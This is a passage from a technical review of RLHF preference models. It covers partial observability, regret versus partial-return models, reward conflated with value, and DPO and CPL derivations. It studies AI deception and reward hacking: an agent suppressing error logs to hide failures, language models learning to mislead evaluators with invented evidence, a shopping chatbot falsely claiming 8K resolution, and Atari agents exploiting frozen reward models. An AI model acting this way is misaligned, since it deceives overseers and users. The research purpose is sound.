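Marklund and Van Roy's annotator sees everything in a clip but may be wrong about what happens after it. An annotator who judges a software agent may see only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when annotators have such a partial view. The problem has become more pressing with agents that carry out long tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that inspecting all their actions is costly, so evaluators rely on partial evidence.

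In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. If a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5, and the installation succeeds half the time, the agent averages 3.5 points when it tries openly (11 or −4) and 3 points when it suppresses the messages (11 or −5).

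After a hidden failure, the annotator sees a log that shows only the driver. The agent may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or failed and hidden the error, for a total of −5. If she thinks both are equally likely, she values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 of an open failure. Suppressing the messages therefore appears to her to be worth $(11 - 2)/2 = 4.5$ on average, so training favours it over the open attempt.

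Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the annotator forms a belief about what happened from what she sees, and that her choices follow the logistic formula applied to the return she expects under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and observations that don't depend on chance, it selects the policy with the highest *apparent* return $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is related to the true return $J$ by

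$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi)$$

Here $\overline{E}^+$ is the average amount by which she overestimates the policy's results, counting zero when she doesn't, and $\overline{E}^-$ is the average amount by which she underestimates them.

Suppose RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one. The selected policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so by the formula the annotator must overestimate it more than the optimal policy or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues say a policy exhibits *deceptive inflation* if it raises its apparent return while increasing overestimation, as when it suppresses the error messages. It exhibits *overjustification* if it reduces underestimation at the expense of true return. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

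Suspicious annotators can cause overjustification. In the example, hiding errors no longer helps the agent once the annotator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But suppose she puts it at 90% and the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but she would value that log at $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -4.4$. An open attempt averages −2.5, both in truth and by her estimate, so training selects it. The agent then makes an attempt that will probably fail, because the log will show that it hid nothing.

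### Experiments on misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this with people. It compared models with about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

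For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two policies, one against a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other against a general reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. The evaluators did not know which model had produced each output.

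| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. With the general one, their approval rate rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8 points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls this contrast a "performance illusion". Evaluators took the full three minutes for both models in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and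 often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

However, these numbers are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, which left persuasive arguments as the main thing to reward.

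Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific setting or the programming training, but they found that training on the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

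Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other aids and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction, though they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The human results still show what can happen when a policy trains against a judge who can't check its claims, as in Lang and colleagues' theory, but they don't measure the effect when the judge can check them.

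*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no such effect for a different behaviour, in which a model fakes compliance with a request instead of refusing it. It compared six released models, some trained only on example responses and others tuned on preferences, and the difference in faking was not significant (p = 0.44). With so few models, only a large difference would have shown up.

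### Errors that more comparisons leave in place

More comparisons average out an annotator's random errors. They can also separate her goals from her false beliefs about the future, if she chooses by bootstrapped return and developers fit a model that assumes she does. More comparisons don't help when she is wrong about what happened in the clip. If she values a hidden failure at −2, she will do so every time, and a larger dataset will only increase the reward model's statistical confidence in that wrong value.

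Lang and colleagues show that developers who try to correct for an annotator's belief might not be able to determine what she wants, even if they know that belief exactly and have unlimited comparisons. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her choices reveal only the average of the rewards she assigns to the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits her choices as well as 0 without suppression and 20 with it, though the second pair would teach the agent to suppress error messages.

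In four simulated versions of the installation tasks, standard RLHF never found the best policy. Training that took the annotator's belief into account found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. Outside a simulation, developers also have to estimate the annotator's belief. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach and finds that the approach's guarantee fails if developers assume a belief that the annotator doesn't hold, as in standard RLHF.

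Another option is to collect feedback after the annotator has seen the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' specifications. When feedback came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' benefit fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. Here the policy creates the false belief. Marklund and Van Roy exclude this case because they treat the annotator's picture of the future as fixed.

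Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for feedback, and both satisfaction and benefit rose. The simulation can be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's feedback. A language model played the shoppers and judges during training. In a separate study with human participants, the chatbots trained on simulated outcomes also did better on both measures.

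## What is learned when the preference model is wrong

Developers usually fit reward models by assuming that annotators choose by partial return. If annotators choose in some other way, the model can still reproduce their choices, but its scores are not rewards. When annotators choose by regret, the scores approximate the optimal advantage, which works fairly well as a reward. When annotators choose by the future they expect, the scores can approximate the state value, and training on state value can produce the worst available policy.

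### Advantage mistaken for reward

The partial return and regret models differ only in that the first sums rewards over a segment and the second sums optimal advantages $A^*$. So if annotators choose by regret but developers fit the partial return model, the function that best reproduces the choices is $A^*$. Knox and colleagues examined what happens when developers mistake this function for a reward and train a policy to maximise its sum.

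On the grid, where every move has a true reward of −1, the fitted function gives 0 to a move towards the goal and −2 to a move away. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 0 in total, and any detour makes the total negative. The best policy is therefore the same as under the true reward.

This holds in general because the best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. No policy can have a total advantage above 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by never taking a suboptimal action. The discount factor doesn't change this, since a discounted sum of zeros is still zero, so developers who fit one-step segments no longer have to guess its value.

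The advantage also makes learning faster. Under the true reward, the agent has to learn by trial and error which moves lead to reward later, whereas the advantage already accounts for later reward. Knox and colleagues fitted the function to 100,000 error-free simulated choices on each of 100 grids. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, needed less experience with the fitted function than with the true reward. Picking the action with the highest fitted score in each state, without any reinforcement learning, worked even better.

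Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial return model has done so well in practice, even though regret better described people's choices when the researchers asked them to compare paths on a grid. They prefer the shortcut of picking the highest-scoring action, but it assumes that annotators choose by regret. If annotators choose by partial return, the fitted function is the true reward, which is −1 for every move on the grid, so the shortcut gives the agent no reason to prefer one direction over another. Training on the sum of the scores can work in either case if the fit is accurate enough.

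### A bias for or against ending the task

Fitted functions contain errors, and the fit may also return $A^* + c$ instead of $A^*$, because adding a constant $c$ to every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. The same is true of partial return.

Suppose $c$ is 1.5 on the grid. A move towards the goal scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. Three moves to the goal total 4.5, but stepping away and back earns 1 each time, and the agent can repeat this forever, so it never reaches the goal. A negative constant causes the opposite error in tasks where the best policy is to carry on indefinitely. Each extra step then lowers the total reward, so the agent tries to end the task.

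Knox and colleagues define a loop as a segment that begins and ends in the same state. In a task without chance or discounting, an agent that maximises the sum will never stop if some loop has a positive total, and it will end the task if every loop has a negative total. They therefore predicted that the highest loop total would show when training on the fitted function does worse than picking the highest-scoring action in each state. A positive total should hurt the trained policy in tasks that ought to end, and a negative total should hurt it in tasks that ought to continue. (Their summary table lists the better method the other way round, which contradicts the reasoning in the text and is probably a misprint.)

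They tested the prediction on 90 grids, none larger than five squares by two. The best policy was to end the task on 60 of them and to wander forever on the other 30, where each ordinary move earned 1. Simulated annotators chose between segments of one or two steps by regret, with or without noise. The datasets had 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, giving 1,080 runs. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

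Mistaking the advantage for a reward thus made no difference in 93% of runs. However, the grids were tiny, and the prediction came from studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so the 73 matches are not an independent test. Knox and colleagues also don't know what makes the highest loop total positive or negative in a given run, so developers can't predict the direction of the bias.

The constant can be determined the same way as for partial return, by including segments in which the task ends early and assigning zeros to the remaining steps. A two-step segment that reaches the goal on its first step then has a fitted total of $c$, while two optimal steps elsewhere total $2c$. An annotator who chooses by regret is indifferent between the two segments, so $c$ must be zero.

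Policies trained on the fitted function did poorly on 30 larger grids without these extra steps and much better with them. The highest score in each state moved closer to zero, especially with more comparisons, but did not reach zero everywhere, so some bias for or against ending the task remains. Knox and colleagues warn that this bias is a particular concern because RLHF is the main safeguard on language models.

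Developers could also make the highest score in each state zero by subtracting it from all the scores in that state. On the 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues still advise against it because it again assumes that annotators choose by regret. If they choose by partial return, subtracting the highest score turns the −1 for every move on the grid into 0, and the agent no longer has an incentive to reach the goal.

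Another approach is to remove endings from the task. Christiano and colleagues did so because the timing of an episode's end reveals information about the goal. They ran each Atari game as one continuous episode and, when simulating annotators, usually replaced the ending with a penalty. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did the same in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. As a result, their agent never learned to resurface in the submarine game Seaquest, because the extra time to shoot enemies outweighed the small penalty for losing the game.

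### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant that concludes she likes vegetables has mistaken a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses the same mistake in reward models. In its model, annotators choose by bootstrapped return, which includes the reward they expect after a clip ends, but developers fit the choices under partial return, which counts only the reward within the clip.

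Their theorem concerns rewards that depend only on the state. Annotators compare pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state $s_0$, the comparisons link all the states directly or through others, and there are unlimited data. If one clip ends in $s$ and the other in $s'$, the difference between the annotator's scores is

$$\big[r(s_0) + V(s)\big] - \big[r(s_0) + V(s')\big] = V(s) - V(s')$$

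The fitted model adds the rewards of both states in each clip, so its difference is $\hat r(s) - \hat r(s')$. The best fit makes the two differences equal for every comparison, which gives

$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + k$$

for some constant $k$. The fitted reward is the annotator's estimate of the future, and the true reward has dropped out.

The result can be harmful even when her estimates are correct. Marklund and colleagues show this with a task that has three states and never ends:

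- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. The agent can stay or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$.
- In the *instrumental state*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move to the goal.
- In the *goal state*, the reward is a large number $M$. The agent always returns to the common state.

When $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$ every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best average any policy can achieve. An agent that reaches the instrumental state and stays there averages −1 per step, the worst possible.

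Because the task never ends, the value of a state is how much more reward the agent will collect from there than it would at its long-run average rate. Let the common state have a value of 0. At the goal, the agent collects 20 in one step, compared with an average of 0.19, and then returns to the common state, so the goal has a value of 19.81. From the instrumental state, it collects −1 and then 20 over two steps, compared with an average of 0.37, so the instrumental state has a value of $19 - 0.37 = 18.63$. The state with the lowest reward therefore has almost as high a value as the goal.

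If these values are the reward, the agent that always moves on collects $18.63 + 19.81 = 38.44$ every 102 steps, or 0.38 per step. The agent that stays in the instrumental state collects 18.63 on every step. Training selects the second agent, whose true average is −1. The constant $k$ doesn't affect the choice, since it raises both averages by the same amount.

A small admixture of value is enough to cause the problem. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function *conflates* reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

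$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*$$

They prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the agent that maximises this mixture stays in the instrumental state if $M is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In the worked example, a $\beta$ of about 6% is enough, or about 0.6% when $M = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

The danger arises when the agent can't visit high-reward states often but can easily revisit some state with high value and low reward. Marklund and colleagues prove the harm only for their three-state task. They expect longer clips to produce a blend of reward and value instead of pure value, and they concede that reward models in practice are unlikely to match their formula for this blend exactly.

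They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward model fitted to choices between transcripts may reward each short abstention because it is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the reward stops. The highest-scoring policy might therefore keep asking for one-minute abstentions and never progress to longer ones.

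### Why advantage is safer than state value

A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell explains the difference. Developers often want to reward progress as well as success, because an agent that receives a reward only at the end learns slowly. In *potential-based shaping*, they assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

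$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Without discounting, the changes around any loop add up to zero, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. Marklund and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist from 1998 that was rewarded for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle it forever. If it had lost as much reward for moving away, each circle would have given it no net reward.

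Knox and colleagues point out that the advantage is a shaped reward of this kind, with the optimal state value as the potential. When outcomes are predictable and there is no discounting,

$$A^*(s,a) = r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

In a stochastic environment, the right-hand side equals the advantage on average. An agent trained on it gets credit once for reaching a better position and loses that credit when it leaves, whereas one trained on state value alone gets the full credit on every step it spends there.

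The three-state task shows the effect on average reward per step:

| Policy | True reward | State value as reward | True reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 18.63 | −1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entering the instrumental state now gives a one-time reward of 18.63, and returning from the goal to the common state gives a penalty of 19.81. These changes cancel over a full cycle, so every policy keeps its true average reward.

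The explanation depends on what the reward model takes as input as well as on how annotators choose. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues uses only pairs of clips that start in the same state. For these pairs, regret and bootstrapped return lead to the same choices if outcomes are predictable, so the theorem would also hold for annotators who choose by regret. Knox and colleagues fit a function of the state and the action, which, unlike a function of the state alone, can score entering the instrumental state differently from staying there.

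Developers also need comparisons between clips that start in different states. Comparing actions within one state shows which action is better, but the reward model could add the same amount to every action's score in that state and still match the comparisons. If it adds more in some states than in others, the agent may linger where the scores are high.

### Evidence from Atari

The Atari reward models of Ibarz and colleagues score four consecutive frames and do not take the action as input. This makes them closer to the functions of state that Marklund and colleagues study, although four frames show some movement.

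Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs on nine games, froze them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents raised the reward model's score while the game score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues interpret two of these cases as the reward model rewarding a means as if it were an end. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to fetch a key, but it stayed on the top rung. In Private Eye, it paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different error, a reward for nearly catching the suspect.

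However, the frozen models appear to come from runs with simulated annotators, who compared clips by the points scored within them. These annotators have no expectations about the future, so the reward model can't have learned any from their choices. Ibarz and colleagues' explanation is that the learned rewards were imprecisely timed. A clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and a choice between two clips doesn't show which frame earned the points. The model can therefore reward the frames leading up to a score as well as the frame that earned it.

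Christiano and colleagues had seen a benign version of this. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, their robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Their simulated annotators always preferred the segment with the higher partial return, so the learned reward may include value even when the preference model is correct.

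Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human annotators are better evidence of conflation. The annotators had been told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

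This evidence is limited because each combination of game and labelling schedule was run only once. Annotators also mislabelled 5–10% of the pairs, an error rate that alone considerably hurts performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Rewarding a means to the goal can also help. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' annotators rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. The resulting agent outperformed one that was trained on the true score and rarely passed a car through random exploration. The two features that Marklund and colleagues identify may explain why this did no harm. An agent in Enduro can pass cars repeatedly, so it has little to gain by stopping just short of one.

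Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. When annotators kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. Marklund and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons leave the fitted reward equal to state value, but their theorem assumes that the annotator's expectations never change. She would keep expecting the agent to fetch the key, however often she saw it idle on the ladder. A real annotator may stop expecting this, and her later choices would then lower the score of the top rung.

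## What the two models imply for language model training

Chatbots hold conversations of many turns, but RLHF usually trains them as if every conversation ended with the next response, ignoring later turns. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the reward model's score is a reward, but correct if the score is an optimal advantage.

### Scoring one response at a time

Suppose a user writes that her program crashes but leaves out the error message. The chatbot can guess at a fix, which is worth 1 on average and ends the conversation. Or it can ask for the message, which is worth 0 in itself but leads to a fix worth 3 on the next turn. Asking is therefore worth more over the whole conversation.

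Annotators who choose by partial return compare a guess worth 1 with a question worth 0, so they pick the guess with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The fitted scores are then accurate rewards, and a policy trained to maximise their sum over the conversation would still learn to ask. But chat training maximises the score of each response separately, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, so the policy learns to guess. Knox and colleagues call this discount factor an unexplained decision, because rewards in a task with several steps are meant to be added up.

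For annotators who choose by regret, asking has an advantage of 0 and guessing has an advantage of $1 - 3 = -2$, so they prefer asking with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Their choices already take the next turn into account, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring response at every turn is also the best policy for the whole conversation. Developers would run the same code under either model of how annotators choose.

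The interpretation starts to matter when developers want a reward they can add up over several turns, such as when they want a chatbot to learn from how its conversations turn out. Under partial return, comparisons of single responses contain no information about which discount factor to use. Fitting a reward under regret would be more consistent, but computing regret is still a research problem for tasks as complex as conversation.

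### Turns and tokens

PPO treats the tokens of a response as a sequence of decisions, so training accounts for each token's effect on what follows, but only up to the end of the response. The user doesn't react between tokens, so a conversation with five responses of 200 tokens each involves 1,000 token choices but only five actions that the user can answer.

Knox and colleagues treat the token-by-token procedure as a way to search for a high-scoring response and take no position on whether it works well. Their argument applies to the score at the end of the response, which can be a reward or an advantage.

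### Whether chat annotators choose by regret

In *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) hypothesizes that chat annotators choose by regret and that engineers apply the regret model without knowing it. Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did, but those people were comparing paths on a grid, not chatbot responses. The success of chatbots is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because for many requests the response that helps most now is also best for the rest of the conversation.

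Researchers could test this by keeping the two responses fixed and varying what annotators know about the user. In the crash example, they could tell one group that the user is waiting to reply and another that she is about to go offline. Annotators who choose by partial return should favour the guess equally in both groups. Annotators who choose by regret should favour the question in the first group and the guess in the second, where the user won't be there to answer.

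This test couldn't distinguish regret from expected return, because both responses continue the same conversation and the value of the starting state cancels. To distinguish them, annotators would have to compare stretches from different conversations, some of which had already gone badly before the stretch began.

The partial return and regret models would also differ if people compared stretches of more than one response. Knox points out that with a discount factor of 0, the partial return model ignores every response after the first, which makes no sense as an account of how people judge a conversation. The regret model counts each response.

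### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this method from the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF.

1. Start from the exact solution to that objective, with $Z(x)$ for the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

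2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

3. To check that $\pi^*$ is the best policy, put this into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise.

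4. Put the same expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels.

What remains depends only on the policy and the reference. Developers replace $\pi^*$ with the policy they are training, $\pi_\theta$, and minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

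This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. The policy therefore still implies a reward for every response. For example, if two responses have scores of 2 and 1, are equally likely under the reference, and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Their implied rewards are then $\ln(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ and $\ln(0.27/0.5) \approx -0.62$. Both are 1.62 lower than the original scores, so the difference between them is still 1.

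*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO's loss has no separate KL penalty term because the reference policy in the loss takes its place. In the original experiments, DPO matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods, including PPO-based ones, with almost no tuning. How overoptimisation appears in DPO remained an open question.

### Contrastive preference learning

DPO compares complete responses to one prompt. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) make a similar substitution for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, but they start from the regret model. CPL computes the advantage directly from the policy, which avoids the compute-intensive calculation of optimal state values.

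The derivation uses *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus of $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each action on top of the reward. The bonus is larger for less probable actions, so the best policy keeps some randomness. Brian Ziebart showed in 2010 that this policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

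In the crash example, asking is worth 3 and guessing is worth 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the best policy asks with probability 0.88 and guesses with probability 0.12. The advantages are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.13 and −2.13. The better action no longer has an advantage of 0, because the state value now includes the bonus for randomness, but the two advantages still differ by 2.

Replacing the advantages in the regret model with log-probabilities gives the CPL loss. With $\tau_w$ for the segment the annotator preferred and $\tau_l$ for the other, and leaving out discounting, it is

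$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_{\tau_w} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\tau_l} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

Developers can minimise this loss by ordinary supervised learning. Hejna and colleagues prove that doing so gives the optimal policy if annotators follow the regret model and there are unlimited comparisons. The loss also determines the arbitrary constant that can bias an agent for or against ending a task, because adding a constant to every advantage would multiply every action's probability by the same factor, and the probabilities would no longer sum to 1.

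#### How the two methods are related

DPO is the special case of CPL in which every segment has one step, both segments start in the same state and a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus. When the task ends after one step, the advantage is $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Two responses to the same prompt have the same $V^*(s)$, so it cancels and leaves the Bradley-Terry formula. With the KL penalty, the advantage becomes $\beta \log (\pi^* / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the expression that DPO uses as a reward.

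DPO can therefore also be interpreted under the regret model. If chat annotators judge each response by its advantage in the KL-penalised conversation, then DPO on single responses optimises for the best policy over the whole conversation, even though its derivation assumes that the conversation ends after one response.

For longer segments, Hejna and colleagues add up the log-ratios over all steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also presents CPL in this KL form and states CPL's assumption that people choose by regret. In chat, a step would be one response, so annotators could compare exchanges of several turns. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of such comparisons for language models.

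#### Actions that nobody compared

With limited data, the loss leaves some probabilities undetermined. Suppose annotators compare two actions, choose each half the time and never see a third. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 both have a loss of 0.69, even though the second mostly takes the action nobody has judged. DPO's loss also leaves such probabilities undetermined, because it too depends only on the difference between the two compared responses.

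Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying the log-probabilities of the rejected segment by a number between 0 and 1. When this number is 0.5, the losses of the two policies become 0.88 and 1.43, so training favours the policy that stays with the actions in the data.

### Experiments with contrastive preference learning

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time and cut 64-step segments from these recordings. A simulated annotator compared the segments by regret, which the researchers estimated with a policy trained to succeed every time.

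The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward model under partial return and then uses it to train a policy by reinforcement learning on the recorded data. When the policies received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers, CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with 10,000 comparisons. When they received images and the annotator had compared every pair of segments, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. With only one comparison for every two segments, CPL and P-IQL did about equally well. CPL trained a single network with 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL trained 9.6 million parameters in 16.5 hours.

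These results are better evidence about the training methods than about the preference models. The annotator chose by regret, so P-IQL learned an approximate advantage and used it as a reward. In theory, this preserves the best policy and even makes learning easier, so CPL's gains probably come from having fewer parts to train and tune.

A smaller experiment used human choices about two simulated walking robots, with 100 comparisons for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. It included a further rival, Preference Transformer, which learns a reward with a transformer network and then applies the same kind of reinforcement learning as P-IQL. Higher scores are better:

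| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues learned that a single person had made the choices in the second dataset using rules planned in advance, so they suspect that those choices didn't follow regret. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

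### Judging the policy that produced the segment

The regret model assumes that annotators judge an action as if the best policy would take over afterward. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that segments come from suboptimal policies, and that CPL wrongly treats them as if they came from an optimal one. It defines negative regret as $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the return from taking the action and then continuing with the policy $\pi$ that produced the segment. Optimal advantage uses $Q^*$ in place of $Q^{\pi}$.

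In the crash example, suppose the chatbot that asks for the error message then finds the fix only one time in five. Asking is worth 0.6 with this chatbot, compared with 3 for the best one. An annotator who accounts for the chatbot's weakness prefers the guess, which is worth 1, and picks it with probability $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$. Under CPL, her choice would count as evidence that asking is a mistake even for a chatbot that can use the answer. Developers can account for this difference between chatbots if they record which policy produced each segment.

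Assmus and colleagues also assume that annotators judge the policy they are watching, with some error in their estimate of how it will continue. Their method, SP3O, published in August 2026, collects comparisons throughout training. In each round:

1. The current policy produces new behaviour, and annotators compare segments of it. Several annotators judge each pair.
2. The share who prefer one segment gives the perceived difference in return. If 44 of 50 prefer it, the difference is $\ln(44/6) \approx 2$, which is the logistic formula run backwards.
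3. Training makes the actions in the preferred segment more probable and those in the other less probable, in proportion to this difference. Limits on each update keep the policy close to the one that produced the segments.

The method involves a trade-off in segment length. Longer segments reduce the effect of an annotator's error about the future, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, 96% of the error remains after a five-step segment and 61% after a 50-step segment. But annotators could watch ten pairs of five-step segments in the time they need to watch one pair of 50-step segments, and fewer comparisons mean more random error.

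In three simulated robot tasks, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that use whole runs, including a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. At the longest time horizon in each task, SP3O did best with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. However, the simulated annotators estimated the future from what happened in the rest of the run, which a person watching a short clip can't see. Each pair also received 50 simulated judgements.

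The researchers also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to produce less toxic text, using single sentences as segments. At the same KL divergence from the original model, SP3O produced less toxic text than online DPO and did about as well as P3O, the method it generalises. When the model wrote longer texts, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two methods became slower.

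This experiment doesn't test the assumption about annotators, because a toxicity classifier made the choices based on each sentence alone. It doesn't involve conversation either, since the sentences come from single continuations of a prompt. Assmus and colleagues didn't compare SP3O with CPL, so the results don't show which assumption about annotators works better.

### What remains without a reward model

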